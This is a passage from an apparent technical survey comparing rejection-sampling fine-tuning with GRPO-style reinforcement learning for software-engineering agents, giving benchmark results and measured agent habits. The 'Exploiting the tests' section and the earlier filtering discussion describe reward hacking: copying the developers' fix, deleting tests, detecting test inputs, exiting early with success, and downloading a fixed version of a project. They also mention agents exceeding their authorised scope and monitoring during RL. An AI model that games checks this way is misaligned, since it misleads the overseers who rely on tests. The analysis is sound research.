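If passing runs differ so much in value, the test filter itself may contribute less than its cost suggests. In SERA, Shen and colleagues replaced it with a check that needs no tests:

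1. The teacher, usually the open model GLM-4.5-Air, gets a randomly chosen function and a vague statement that it has a certain type of problem. It explores the project and makes a change.
2. The teacher writes a description of the change, in the style of a developer's proposal.
3. In a new run, the teacher gets only this description and tries to make the same change.
4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

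The score is the share of the first patch that reappears in the second:

r = (lines that appear in both patches) / (lines in the first patch).

If the first patch has ten changed lines and the second contains six of them, r is 0.6. Shen and colleagues call a run "soft-verified" if r is between 0 and 1, and "hard-verified" if r is exactly 1. Even a hard-verified run has not passed any tests, so the teacher may have made the same wrong change twice.

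In one experiment, Qwen3-32B was trained on up to 7,400 runs with a minimum r of 0 (no check), 0.25, 0.75 or 1. The scores differed by at most 2.9 points, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.066). However, that p-value is close to the usual limit of 0.05, and the test seems to rest on only 12 scores, so it can't rule out a difference of a few points. The experiment does show that students can learn a lot from unchecked runs.

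By contrast, removing the teacher's written reasoning from 4,200 runs and leaving only its tool calls cut the student's score from 41.0% to 23.0%. For these students, the teacher's reasoning mattered far more than whether its two patches agreed.

The experiment doesn't compare the line check with a test filter on the same runs. In the closest comparison, Qwen3-32B was trained on 4,776 Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from either SWE-smith or SERA. It scored 25.3% with SWE-smith's runs, which had passed tests, and 30.0% with SERA's hard-verified runs. This shows that runs selected without tests can be competitive with runs selected with them, but not that the line check is better, because the tasks also differed and SWE-smith's data work better with the older Qwen2.5.

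In Han's more direct comparison, a student trained on 500 passing runs had about the same loss as one trained on 500 random runs, about half of which would have failed (p = 0.78). Filtering did have a small benefit in the SWE-Dev and Step Rejection Fine-Tuning experiments, which measured solved tasks rather than loss.

Producing SERA's 16,000 runs and training a student on them cost about $3,000 on rented hardware, or $1,500 through a commercial service. The student scored 46.6%. Shen and colleagues calculate that SERA matches SWE-smith's score at one fifty-seventh of the cost.

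Little of that saving comes from dropping the tests. The estimate for SWE-smith, $0.52 per run, is mostly Claude's fees and leaves out the cost of running tests. SERA saves money by using a cheaper teacher and by needing fewer runs to reach the same score. The main advantage of doing without tests is that builders can use projects whose tests are missing or poor, including private ones. The teacher still needs a container to run commands in.

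### When filtering by tests matters

The value of the filter depends largely on who produced the runs. With a strong teacher, filtering adds only a little to plain imitation. When Shen and colleagues compared thresholds in SERA, the student scored about 44% with the largest training sets and the teacher scored 50.5%, so the student could still learn from unfiltered runs. They suggest that verification may become necessary once a student has learned what it can from unchecked runs.

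In self-training, the filter matters much more. A model that imitates all its own runs is learning to do what it already does, so on average it learns nothing. Any improvement in its success rate has to come from keeping only some of the runs, and the tests determine which. Tests are also essential on tasks that the teacher seldom solves. FailForge, for example, relied on them to find the few new attempts that had succeeded.

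Keeping only passing runs makes shortcuts more common in the training set, especially when success is rare. Suppose an agent copies a later fix in 2% of its runs and always passes when it does. Copied fixes then make up 4% of the training set if half of all runs pass, and 20% if only a tenth pass. Training another round on the new model's successes would raise the share again. A wrong fix that weak tests always accept would become more common in the same way.

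Builders who train for one round on a capable teacher's runs therefore probably lose little by doing without tests. Those who train a model repeatedly on its own runs need tests that are hard to pass by accident and repositories with the answers removed. Online RL needs the same safeguards because it also rewards any run that passes, and does so over many more updates.

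## Online reinforcement learning: how it differs and what it adds

GRPO, the form of online RL used to train most of the agents below, learns from failed runs as well as successful ones by comparing attempts at the same task.

### One GRPO update

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one task and two of them pass the tests. A GRPO update then takes four steps:

1. Each passing run earns a reward of 1 and each failing run earns 0, so the group's mean reward is 0.2.
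2. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.8 for each success and −0.2 for each failure.
3. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ten rewards, which is 0.4, gives +2 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. These numbers are the runs' advantages.
4. Every token that the model wrote in a run gets that run's advantage. The update makes the tokens in the two successful runs more likely and the tokens in the eight failed runs less likely.

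In symbols,

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + δ),

where δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

RFT would train on the two successes, giving each a weight of 1, and ignore the other eight runs. The two methods also weight tasks differently.

| Runs that pass | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total weight on successes, GRPO | The same, RFT |
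|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | −0.33 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | +2 | −0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | +0.33 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 0 | 10 |

In RFT without a cap on runs per task, a task that the model solves nine times gets nine times the weight of a task it solves once. GRPO gives the two tasks the same weight, so easy tasks don't dominate training in the same way.

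Like RFT, GRPO gives every step in a run the same credit. If the agent finds the right file and then writes a bad fix, the −0.5 applies to the search as well as the fix. Golubev and colleagues say that applying one score to thousands of tokens is noisy and inefficient.

Runs are expensive to produce, so training usually takes several small steps on each batch. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the runs. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it. For a token with advantage A, the update maximises the smaller of

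ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A,

where "clip" means that values of ρ outside the range count as its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, a token in a successful run gets no further push once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. A token in a failed run gets no further push once it has fallen to 0.8 times its earlier probability.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all ten runs fail, the mean reward and every advantage are 0, so the group contributes nothing to the update. The group also contributes nothing if all ten pass. RFT also gets no training data from ten failures, but it would train on all ten successes.

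This wastes most of the computation on hard tasks. A model that solves a task 5% of the time will fail all ten attempts in 60% of groups, and a model with a 1% success rate will do so in 90%. GRPO can learn from failures only when the same group contains a success, so neither GRPO nor RFT can learn from tasks that the model never solves.

DAPO, an extension of GRPO from 2025, makes four changes:

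- It drops runs with an advantage of 0, so that the computation goes to groups with mixed results.
- It raises the upper limit on ρ but not the lower one, which gives unlikely actions more room to grow. The aim is to stop the model from settling on a few actions too early.
- It averages over all the tokens in a batch. GRPO averages within each run first, so every run counts equally. In DAPO, a run of 20,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 2,000.
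- It subtracts a penalty from the reward of very long runs.

Golubev and colleagues used DAPO with a penalty for long runs. In their first stage of RL, the penalty starts after ten steps and rises linearly to 1 at the 40-step limit. A successful run therefore gets a reward of 0.5 if it takes 25 steps and 0 if it takes 40, the same as a quick failure. By this formula, a group of ten failures can still change the model if the runs differ in length. A failure after 12 steps scores higher than one after 40, so training on such a group would teach the agent to fail sooner.

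### Both methods on one model

The best experiment for comparing RFT with online RL is the one Golubev and colleagues published in August 2025, because both stages began with the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and used no stronger teacher. They selected 7,249 of 21,336 real Python tasks, excluding those with unclear issues, fixes that touched more than seven files, or tests that gave different results over 50 repetitions.

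The untrained model attempted each task ten times, with a worked example in its prompt. About 9% of the attempts (6,548) passed, and the model trained once on these successful runs. RL then started from this RFT model. In each iteration, the current model made ten attempts at each of 300 tasks and trained on the results.

When progress slowed, they began a second stage of RL with longer runs and harder tasks. They removed tasks the agent had never solved and those it already solved about two-thirds of the time, leaving 2,028. The table gives the scores on SWE-bench Verified and on two sets of newer tasks that were not in the training data.

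| Model | Verified, pass@1 | Verified, pass@10 | May 2025 tasks, pass@1 | June 2025 tasks, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After RFT | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After RL, stage 1 | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After RL, stage 2 | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

RFT added 9.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, and RL added another 18.5. Each pass@1 score averages ten evaluations, with a standard error of at most 0.5 points on that benchmark, so evaluation noise can't explain the gap. The first stage of RL also raised scores on newer tasks, by 14 points on the May tasks and 10 on the June tasks, which is good evidence that the model hadn't merely memorised familiar problems.

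The evidence that the second stage helped is weaker. It added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on the newer tasks. The final model was also evaluated with up to 131,000 tokens of context, compared with 65,000 for the earlier one, so some of the 3.3 points may come from the longer context.

Pass@10 rose from 43.0% to 58.4%, so the final model solved 77 more of the 500 tasks within ten attempts. RL may have taught it to solve tasks that had been out of reach, or made it more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Greater reliability alone can raise pass@10. A model that solves a task 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and if training raises the 2% to 20%, that chance rises to 89%. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to give the RFT model hundreds of attempts at each newly solved task.

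### What the comparison does not control

The two stages differed in much more than the training objective.

| | RFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Runs sampled | About 72,500 | At least 100,000 |
| Model that produced them | The untrained model | The current model, starting from the RFT model |
| Rounds of sampling | 1 | More than 100 |
| Updates to the model | 50 | At least 200 |
| Longest training text | 65,000 tokens | 65,000, then 131,000 tokens |
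| Failed runs | Discarded | Used |

Any of these differences could account for part of the 18.5-point gap. In particular, the experiment ran only one round of RFT. After that round, the model solved tasks about twice as often, so ten more attempts at each training task would have produced roughly twice as many successful runs as in the first round. Training on those runs might have closed some of the gap.

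Pan and colleagues' agents had almost stopped improving after two rounds of RFT, but they had only 230 tasks to learn from, compared with 7,249 here.

The experiment also used RFT only to prepare the model for RL. It therefore shows that a long period of RL adds a great deal to one light round of RFT, but not how much of that gain RFT would have achieved with the same resources.

### Learning from failures without fresh runs

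*SWE-Dev* helps separate two of these differences, learning from failures and collecting new runs during training, because it did only the first. RFT did slightly better there than KTO and OREO, which both learn from stored failures.

Wang and colleagues also split their 2,300 successful runs between RFT and OREO in different proportions. Using all of them for RFT worked best, at 21.2%. They suggest the two offline methods suffered because most of the successful and failed examples came from different sources. The successes came from DeepSeek-V3, while the failures came from both DeepSeek-V3 and the student. The student could therefore learn to tell the two models' styles apart without learning much about fixing bugs.

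If training on stored failures adds so little, the large gain from RL may depend more on fresh runs. This is tentative, because KTO and OREO differ from GRPO in other ways. The scores are also noisy. RFT went from 18.0% with 2,000 runs to 21.2% with 2,300, so a gap of about one point is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### RL without an imitation stage

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) shows that an agent can improve through RL alone. The company and the research team Agentica started with Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model that already solved 23% of SWE-bench Verified. They trained it on 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of executable environments, and excluded projects that also appear in the benchmark. After 200 updates, it scored 42.2%, averaged over 16 evaluations, and its pass@16 was 71.0%.

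Each update used eight runs on each of 64 tasks, and training took about 100,000 runs in total. It used 64 H100 GPUs for six days, or about 9,200 GPU-hours.

This version of GRPO does not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with two successes in ten, each success therefore has an advantage of about +0.8 and each failure about −0.2. A rare success still gets a larger advantage than a common one, but the difference is smaller than in ordinary GRPO.

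The same team first tried imitation, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on runs from Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, with and without those models' reasoning. The resulting scores were slightly below the SWE-smith student's 40.2%. This is the closest we have to a direct comparison of imitating a strong teacher and pure RL on one base model, and the two scored about the same. The team gives few details of the imitation training, so a better imitation result may have been possible.

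RL failed to improve any of these four imitation-trained models in 100 iterations, whereas it greatly improved the RFT model that Golubev and colleagues had trained on its own runs. One possible reason is that imitating Claude may have made the student's attempts too similar, which would leave few groups with both successes and failures. Together AI doesn't report whether this happened, and it warns against treating its failed experiments as proof that an approach can't work.

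The choice of tasks also mattered. Training on tasks from SWE-Gym or SWE-smith gave only limited gains, and the model often failed every attempt in a group. R2E-Gym worked better, which the team attributes to its range of difficulty. As the model improved, there were always slightly harder tasks that it could sometimes solve.

### When RL fails

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports an extreme form of the same problem. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO on about 280 SWE-bench tasks. Within 30 updates, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03. The model ended up writing outputs of about four tokens.

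Verma then tried five more versions of the set-up. Limits on how fast the model could change, a lower learning rate and partial rewards eventually kept training stable for 146 updates, but the model still didn't get better at fixing bugs. Its average reward was 0.196 near the start and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of runs passed any test.

The partial rewards prevented groups in which every run scored 0, but the model could earn them by issuing commands, producing output or changing files, without fixing anything. Verma concludes that RL mainly strengthens what a model can already do some of the time, and that this model solved too few tasks for RL to build on.

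That explanation is consistent with the arithmetic when every run in a group fails, but the set-up also made success harder. In the final version the agent had at most ten turns, while successful runs in SWE-Gym averaged about 19. There were also only 280 tasks, compared with 4,500 in DeepSWE. The experiment shows that stable training isn't enough, but it provides little evidence about what a 14-billion-parameter model could learn with more turns and easier tasks.

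Larger projects have trouble with stability too. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes in its background section that RL for agents often becomes unstable or collapses when runs exceed a few dozen steps. To avoid this, the team applied RL to a fixed workflow in which the model writes a whole patch in one response.

They set aside tasks that the model failed in all 16 attempts and brought them back as the model improved. When progress slowed, they added recent successful answers to each new batch, which in effect mixes some RFT into the RL. After RL, they fine-tuned the model to imitate 5,000 public agent runs, and it then solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent scaffold.

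### Two ways to destabilise training

Midway through training, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the program that generates the model's text, and the new version silently turned on two filters that exclude unlikely tokens. Scores rose at first, but the change made them fall after five to ten iterations.

The cause was probably the ratio ρ. The training code calculated it as if the runs came from the model's full set of probabilities, but the filters had removed some of the options and made the others more likely. Every ratio was therefore slightly wrong, and the errors accumulated. Performance recovered once the team turned the filters off. RFT doesn't use this ratio, so the filters would have changed which runs it imitated but would not have caused this error.

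Golubev and colleagues also warn that discarding runs that exceed the maximum length can make loops more common. Many builders discard these runs because they consider the reward from a run cut off partway unreliable. In this project, the over-long runs were often loops, so discarding them removed examples that would have made looping less likely.

Together AI instead recommends excluding runs that reach the step limit, fill the context or time out from the update, as it did in DeepSWE. It argues that an agent may find a correct patch by luck and then keep editing unrelated files until the run ends. If the tests still pass, ordinary RL rewards those edits too. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, excluding such runs prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

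The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about over-long runs that fail and the second is about those that pass. A builder could exclude only the passing ones. Golubev and colleagues' step penalty comes close to this, since a run that reaches the limit earns 0 even if its patch is correct. Neither team compares these options directly.

### How much RL adds to good imitation

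RL added far more to the Nebius agent than to agents that had already learned from many successful runs. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Before training | After imitation | After RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, 72B | 11.4% | 20.5% | 39.0% | +18.5 |
| Together AI, 32B | 23% | – | 42.2% | +19 |
| SWE-World, 4B | – | 25.6% | 30.0% | +4.4 |
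| SWE-World, 32B | 6.2% | 52.0% | 55.0% | +3.0 |
| SWE-Master, 32B | – | 57.8% | 61.4% | +3.6 |

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained agents without running any project code. Ordinary file commands still worked, but one language model predicted what each program would print, and another predicted whether the final patch would pass the tests. RL then rewarded patches that the second model predicted would pass. Wrong predictions could have reinforced bad patches, so rewards based on real tests might have given a larger gain.

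*SWE-Master* (2026) also tested both agents with a selection method that picks one of eight attempts. The imitation-trained agent reached 70.2% and the RL agent 70.8%, so RL's lead shrank from 3.6 points to 0.6, or three tasks out of 500. This suggests that RL mostly made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve in some of its attempts. A user who can run eight attempts and select one this way would gain little from RL.

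The small gains in two of the projects may understate what RL can add after imitation. Those projects may have run RL for too short a time, and the remaining tasks are harder, so each further point is harder to gain. But these results suggest that much of the gain in the Nebius experiment could also have come from better training runs.

### Going past the limit of imitation

In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL can help after imitation has stopped improving a model. They trained an agent to write tests for reported bugs. A test counted as a success if it failed on the original code and passed after the developers' fix.

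The student was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, and its teacher was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the success rates on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Successful tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained student | 22.2% |
| After imitating 5,000 teacher runs | 39.6% |
| After a further 200 GRPO updates | 62.2% |
| Teacher | 73.4% |

Doubling the imitation data to 10,000 runs gave no further gain, so more of the same data would not have matched RL. Imitation stopped improving the student while it was still much worse than the teacher.

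The student still needed to learn by imitation first. When Tao, Peng and colleagues applied GRPO to the untrained student, its reward stayed low and unsteady. They think this happened because most of its runs ended without a valid test, so the groups rarely contained a success to learn from.

The comparison favours RL in one respect. The imitation data included any valid test that failed on the original code, even if it also failed on the corrected code. RL rewarded only tests that passed after the fix, and gave a larger reward to those that also distinguished good patches from bad ones. Imitation therefore provided less information about what makes a test correct. Applying the same check to the teacher's runs, as RFT would, might have raised the 39.6%.

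The runs a model imitates can affect later RL more than its score after imitation suggests. The team trained another copy on runs from GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger teacher, but without that model's reasoning. This copy scored 35.4% after imitation, about four points below the earlier copy, but RL raised it to only 36.2%. Both the teacher and the presence of reasoning changed, so it isn't clear which was responsible. Still, like the failed attempts in DeepSWE, the result shows that a reasonable score after imitation doesn't guarantee that RL will work.

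The project also applied RL to a separate agent that fixes the bugs. Training on tasks that the model solved less than 40% of the time raised its score from 61.2% to 68.3% before it received any feedback from generated tests. The starting model scored about as high as SWE-Master's agent after RL, so RL can add several points even when the starting score is high.

### Lower cost or a higher ceiling?

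The case for supervised training is strongest when a good teacher already exists. SERA's student scored 46.6%, compared with DeepSWE's 42.2%, and cost about $3,000 in sampling and training. DeepSWE's final training run would cost about $18,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, not counting the failed experiments.

Supervised training isn't always cheap. The runs for CoderForge, a later Together AI dataset, cost $130,000 and raised Qwen3-32B to 59.4%, 17 points above what DeepSWE reached with the same model. The two projects also used different tasks, so the choice of method may not explain the whole gap.

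These costs also leave out the teacher's own training, and the builders of the strongest models have no better teacher to imitate.

RL's main advantage should be that it doesn't limit the student to a teacher's level, since its training signal comes from the tests. The experiments here show only that RL can improve an agent after imitation has stalled. The test-writing agent improved well past that point but remained 11 points below its teacher, and the Nebius agent and DeepSWE had no teacher to exceed. An agent that outscored its teacher after RL, but not before, would be much better evidence that RL can overcome this limit.

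Self-training with RFT also has no outside teacher, so the more important question is whether GRPO gets more from a model's own runs than repeated RFT does. None of these experiments compares the two with equal computation. *From Patches to Trajectories* matched computation, but it compared RFT with another way of preparing supervised data rather than with GRPO. It gave RFT four passes over the SWE-Gym tasks, at about 68 GPU-hours each, and found that the extra passes helped only on tasks that the teacher solved at least once.

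A fair comparison of RFT and RL on software tasks would start both from the same model and give them the same tasks, context length and number of runs. With a budget of 100,000 runs, about what DeepSWE used, RFT could have ten rounds of 10,000, each sampled from the latest model. Adding a version of GRPO that ignores failed runs would show whether RL's advantage comes from learning from failures or from updating its data more often.

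## Habits after rejection sampling and after reinforcement learning

To find out whether RL agents work differently from RFT agents, researchers would have to train one model both ways and count the same habits in each version. The closest experiment tracks one model through imitation and then RL, but it measures most of the habits only before and after imitation.

### One model at three stages

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 230 of the SWE-bench Verified issues and tested it on the other 270. In the imitation stage, the model learned from its own runs rather than a stronger model's. A dash in the table means the paper gives no figure.

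| | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| Solved in at least one of eight attempts | 46.7% | 51.1% | 60.7% |
| Distinct edit locations per issue, over eight attempts | 1.41 | 1.98 | – |
| Steps to first submission | 62.5 | 56.0 | – |
| Runs that reproduce the bug before editing | 94.4% | 92.1% | – |
| Runs that test after the fix | 91.9% | 93.1% | – |
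| Wrong patches that the agent's tests reject | 70.0% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| Correct patches that the agent's tests accept | 68.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |

Imitation mostly changed how the agent searched. Its eight attempts covered more places in the code, it read slightly more files before its first edit (2.19, up from 1.87), and it submitted about six steps sooner. Its debugging routine hardly changed, but the untrained model already reproduced the bug and tested its fix in more than 90% of runs, so there was little room for improvement.

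The reproduction figure should be treated with some caution, because the same untrained model reproduced the bug first in only 15.7% of its runs on SWE-bench Lite, which draws on the same collection of Python issues. A gap that large suggests the prompts or the method of counting reproductions differed between the two benchmarks.

Imitation had helped the model solve nine more of the 270 issues, and RL then helped it solve another 21, a gain of 7.8 points. When the team applied the same RL to the untrained model, its score rose by only 4.0 points, to 35.9%. They think the imitation-trained model gained more because its attempts were more varied, so more groups had the mixed results GRPO needs to learn. The paper doesn't report how many groups had mixed results.

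The imitation stage weighted its training runs, unlike plain RFT. A run got full weight only if its patch passed the hidden tests, but some runs with unconfirmed patches got a weight of 0.6 or 0.25, so the training data include incorrect repairs. The team also gave extra weight to short runs and to runs that explored unusual locations, so the earlier submissions and wider search are partly a result of the weighting. With plain RFT on the same data, the agent edited 1.63 distinct locations per issue and solved 34.1% of issues, which accounts for about two-fifths of the increase in locations and two-thirds of the increase in the score.

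The team had also studied all 270 test issues while designing the method, so the tasks were not entirely new. But RL added about the same amount on repositories that appeared in training (7.7 points) as on those that didn't (7.8), which makes it unlikely that the model just memorised particular projects.

### What the RL reward paid for

The largest change in the table is in the agent's tests, for which the reward included points. In each run, the agent wrote a patch and a test for it. A program then introduced small errors into the patch, such as shifting a boundary, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote further wrong versions. The agent earned credit for each wrong version its test caught with an assertion, a line that specifies what the result must be. It lost credit when the test's result on its own patch disagreed with the hidden tests.

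For the Django username issue, a wrong patch might correct the pattern in only one of the two validator classes. A test would have to check a bad username against both classes to be sure of catching this mistake.

A correct patch earned 3 points, and the other terms could change the reward by at most 2.6, so a correct run always scored higher than an incorrect one. Smaller terms rewarded the agent for editing a different place from its other attempts and for reproducing the bug first. Under a reward like this, a habit may become more common because it earns points directly, even if it doesn't help fix the bug.

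To separate these effects, Mohsin and colleagues also ran GRPO from the same imitation-trained model with a reward only for correct patches. This agent solved 39.6% of the issues and rejected 78.0% of wrong patches. RL with this reward alone therefore accounted for more than half of the gain in solved issues (4.4 of 7.8 points), but only about a third of the gain in rejecting wrong patches (5.0 of 14.4 points), with the rest coming from the reward for good tests.

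The agent may also have learned more about testing from imitation than the table shows. Its tests rejected 51% of wrong patches written by independent systems before training, 62% after imitation and 74% after RL, so the two stages contributed about equally.

The paper's assertion counts are harder to interpret. The median test contained no assertions before training, none after imitation and 11 after RL. According to the paper, a test with no assertions can't reject anything, yet the untrained model's tests rejected 70% of wrong patches. Perhaps those tests rejected patches by crashing, or the two measurements used different tests.

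RL also greatly improved an agent's tests in EXECCRITIC. Tao and colleagues suggest that this is because imitation reproduces the behaviour in a fixed set of teacher runs, while RL rewards the valid tests that the student itself writes and penalises the invalid ones. They also rewarded good tests, so neither project shows that an agent rewarded only for correct patches would learn to test this well.

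### Habits under a pass-or-fail reward

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with GRPO on 5,545 tasks. In each task, the agent had to rebuild a function that the team had removed from a real project. The agent received a reward of 1 if it passed the hidden tests and 0 if it failed, with no reward for good habits.

They compared three habits early and late in training:

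- Exploration is the number of different read or search requests before the first edit.
- Drafting is the share of the code the agent writes that already appeared in its reasoning.
- Self-checking is the number of different verification commands after the last edit. Repeating a command doesn't add to the count.

They took the same measurements on three benchmarks that were not part of the training data.

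| Tasks | Exploration | Drafting | Self-checking | Turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 27.2 → 40.1 | 36% → 63% | 2.03 → 2.53 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing issues) | 23.1 → 35.5 | 30% → 65% | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench (writing whole programs) | 55.7 → 83.6 | 11% → 36% | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line work) | 11.9 → 16.8 | – | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

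Exploration rose by between 40% and 55% on all three benchmarks. But runs became longer on two of them and shorter on the third, so the agent hadn't simply learned to do more of everything. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that RL cut the median run from 150 steps to 98 on a set of 113 coding tasks, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. Whether RL lengthens runs apparently depends on the tasks and on how the model worked before training.

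It is less clear that the new habits caused the higher scores. Ye and colleagues compared runs on the same task by the same version of the model. Runs in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). For exploration, which had grown consistently, the difference was only 0.7 points (−1.9 to 3.7). Even for checks, the causation could be reversed, since an agent that already has a working patch may be more likely to write a check for it.

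*LEGO-RL* (2026) counted more habits, using 420 runs from each end of one RL training run in OpenHands.

| | Start of RL | End of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Files explored before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Runs that read back an edited file | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs that run the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Runs that reproduce the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Runs that solve the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |
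| Runs that the agent ends explicitly | 88.3% | 91.9% |

The agent explored more and checked its work more, but became only slightly better at solving tasks after a command had failed. GRPO does train on failed runs, but it makes every step in them less likely without showing the agent what it should have done instead.

Neither project trained the same model with RFT, so RFT might have produced the same habits. The experiment by Mohsin and colleagues suggests that it would have encouraged reading before editing. Imitation raised the number of files read before the first edit on all five benchmarks, for instance from 4.71 to 6.81 on SWE-bench Pro.

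The best-known claims about habits under RL come from DeepSWE, which Together AI trained without any imitation. The team reports that after fixing a bug, the agent thinks through unusual inputs, writes a script to try them, and then looks for the project's own tests. The agent also wrote about 2,000 tokens of thought to work out a bug fix, but only 100 to 200 for simple steps such as searching for a word. The team calls these observations anecdotes. It gives no counts from before and after training and no comparison with an imitation-trained agent, so the model may already have done some of this before RL.

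The team also argues that excluding runs that hit a limit encourages careful testing, because the agent then earns a reward only when it decides to submit. In a training run with this rule, the agent wrote less at each step but took more steps. This is consistent with more testing, but the extra steps may have been for something else.

### Does the agent use what a failure tells it?

Telling an untrained model to keep checking its work does little. Mohsin and colleagues had such a model assume each submitted patch was wrong and reassess it, up to three times. The model left the code unchanged in 78% to 85% of these reviews. It solved 36.8% of the 500 issues, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt, and took 4.6 times as many steps.

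In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL helps a model use information about a failure. Their agent, built on Qwen3.5-4B, attempted an issue. If its patch failed the hidden tests, the agent tried again on a clean copy of the project. In one version of the second attempt, it saw the failed patch and the test output, while in the other it saw only the original issue.

The paper compares the untrained model, a model trained with ordinary GRPO, and a model trained with the paper's own method. This method gives the agent a second attempt after each failure during training, with the failed patch and test output in its prompt. Each attempt gets its own reward, so a later success doesn't reward the patch that failed. The table gives the share of initially failed issues that each model solved on the second attempt.

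| Training | Second attempt without the evidence | Second attempt with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| GRPO with practice after failures (FC-SWE) | 17.0% | 19.0% |

Ordinary GRPO made the agent's second attempts more successful, whether or not it saw why the first had failed, but it still did worse when it saw why. Part of the reason may be that the agent tends to repeat the same idea when it sees its failed patch. Even for the FC-SWE agent, seeing only the patch lowered the success rate from 17.0% to 15.7%, while seeing only the test output raised it to 20.4%.

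In one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, both trained agents at first failed two tests because of a warning. The GRPO agent submitted the same patch again, while the FC-SWE agent removed the warning and passed.

Support for this finding is only moderately strong. The FC-SWE agent solved about 17 more issues when it saw evidence of its failure, out of 874 failures over three passes through the benchmark, which could be chance. A better comparison is with an agent trained on second attempts that did *not* include such evidence. When later shown evidence of a failure, that agent recovered 12.6% of the time, compared with 19.0% for the FC-SWE agent. This difference is too large to come from random variation between evaluations, although the team trained only one model of each kind.

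The habit also didn't keep growing. In a separate evaluation, further training slightly raised the share of issues solved on the first attempt, from 43.2% to 43.8%, while the recovery rate fell from 20.4% to 15.7%.

FC-SWE used up to twice as many attempts per update as ordinary GRPO, so the two didn't use equal computation. The agent also received the output of the hidden tests, which a real user couldn't provide. Most importantly for this comparison, Liufu and colleagues didn't try RFT. An RFT version would keep the successful second attempts and train a student model to imitate them, with the failed first attempts still in its context. If that worked as well as FC-SWE, practice at retrying after a failure would matter more than the choice between RFT and RL.

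### Exploiting the tests

Both methods reward any patch that passes the tests, however the agent produced it. An agent can pass without solving the task by copying the developers' fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists other ways, including deleting tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and ending the program early with a success code.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's models tended to exploit rewards in early experiments, and describes agents downloading a later version of a project that already contained the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes using another model to monitor the agent's behaviour during RL, because the tests can't show how the agent produced a patch.

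RL doesn't necessarily cause more exploitation than RFT. In the earlier example, an agent passes by copying the fix in 2% of its runs. If its other runs kept passing half the time, perfect RFT would raise that share to 57% after six rounds and 95% after ten. Online RL would also tend to raise it, through many smaller updates. This suggests that the amount of repeated training matters more than whether the method also learns from failures.

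But GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, including a copied fix in a group where every honest attempt fails. So it reinforces shortcuts most strongly on tasks that the agent can't yet solve honestly.

GRPO has an advantage when a monitor catches the shortcut. If the run that copied gets a reward of 0 and another run in the group passes without copying, GRPO makes copying less likely, whereas RFT only leaves the run that copied out of the training data.

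In 2026, developers also reported agents acting beyond their authorised scope, but no matched comparison traces this to RL rather than RFT.

### The two methods side by side

The table brings together the measurements for each habit. "Empty" means that none of the studies discussed here measured it.

| Habit | After RFT or similar imitation | After online RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the bug | 94.4% → 92.1% of runs (Mohsin and colleagues); in SWE-smith, the rate depended on how the training issues were worded | 6.7% → 11.2% of runs (*LEGO-RL*) |
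| Testing the fix | 91.9% → 93.1% of runs (Mohsin and colleagues) | More varied checks after the last edit, 2.03 → 2.53 (Ye and colleagues) |
| Retrying after a failure | Self-correction in 77.9% → 81.2% of runs (Mohsin and colleagues) | Better second attempts, but worse with evidence than without it (Liufu and colleagues) |
| Looping | Fell in five of SWE-Gym's six comparisons | Empty for ordinary RL; DeLoop tested only a penalty for loops |
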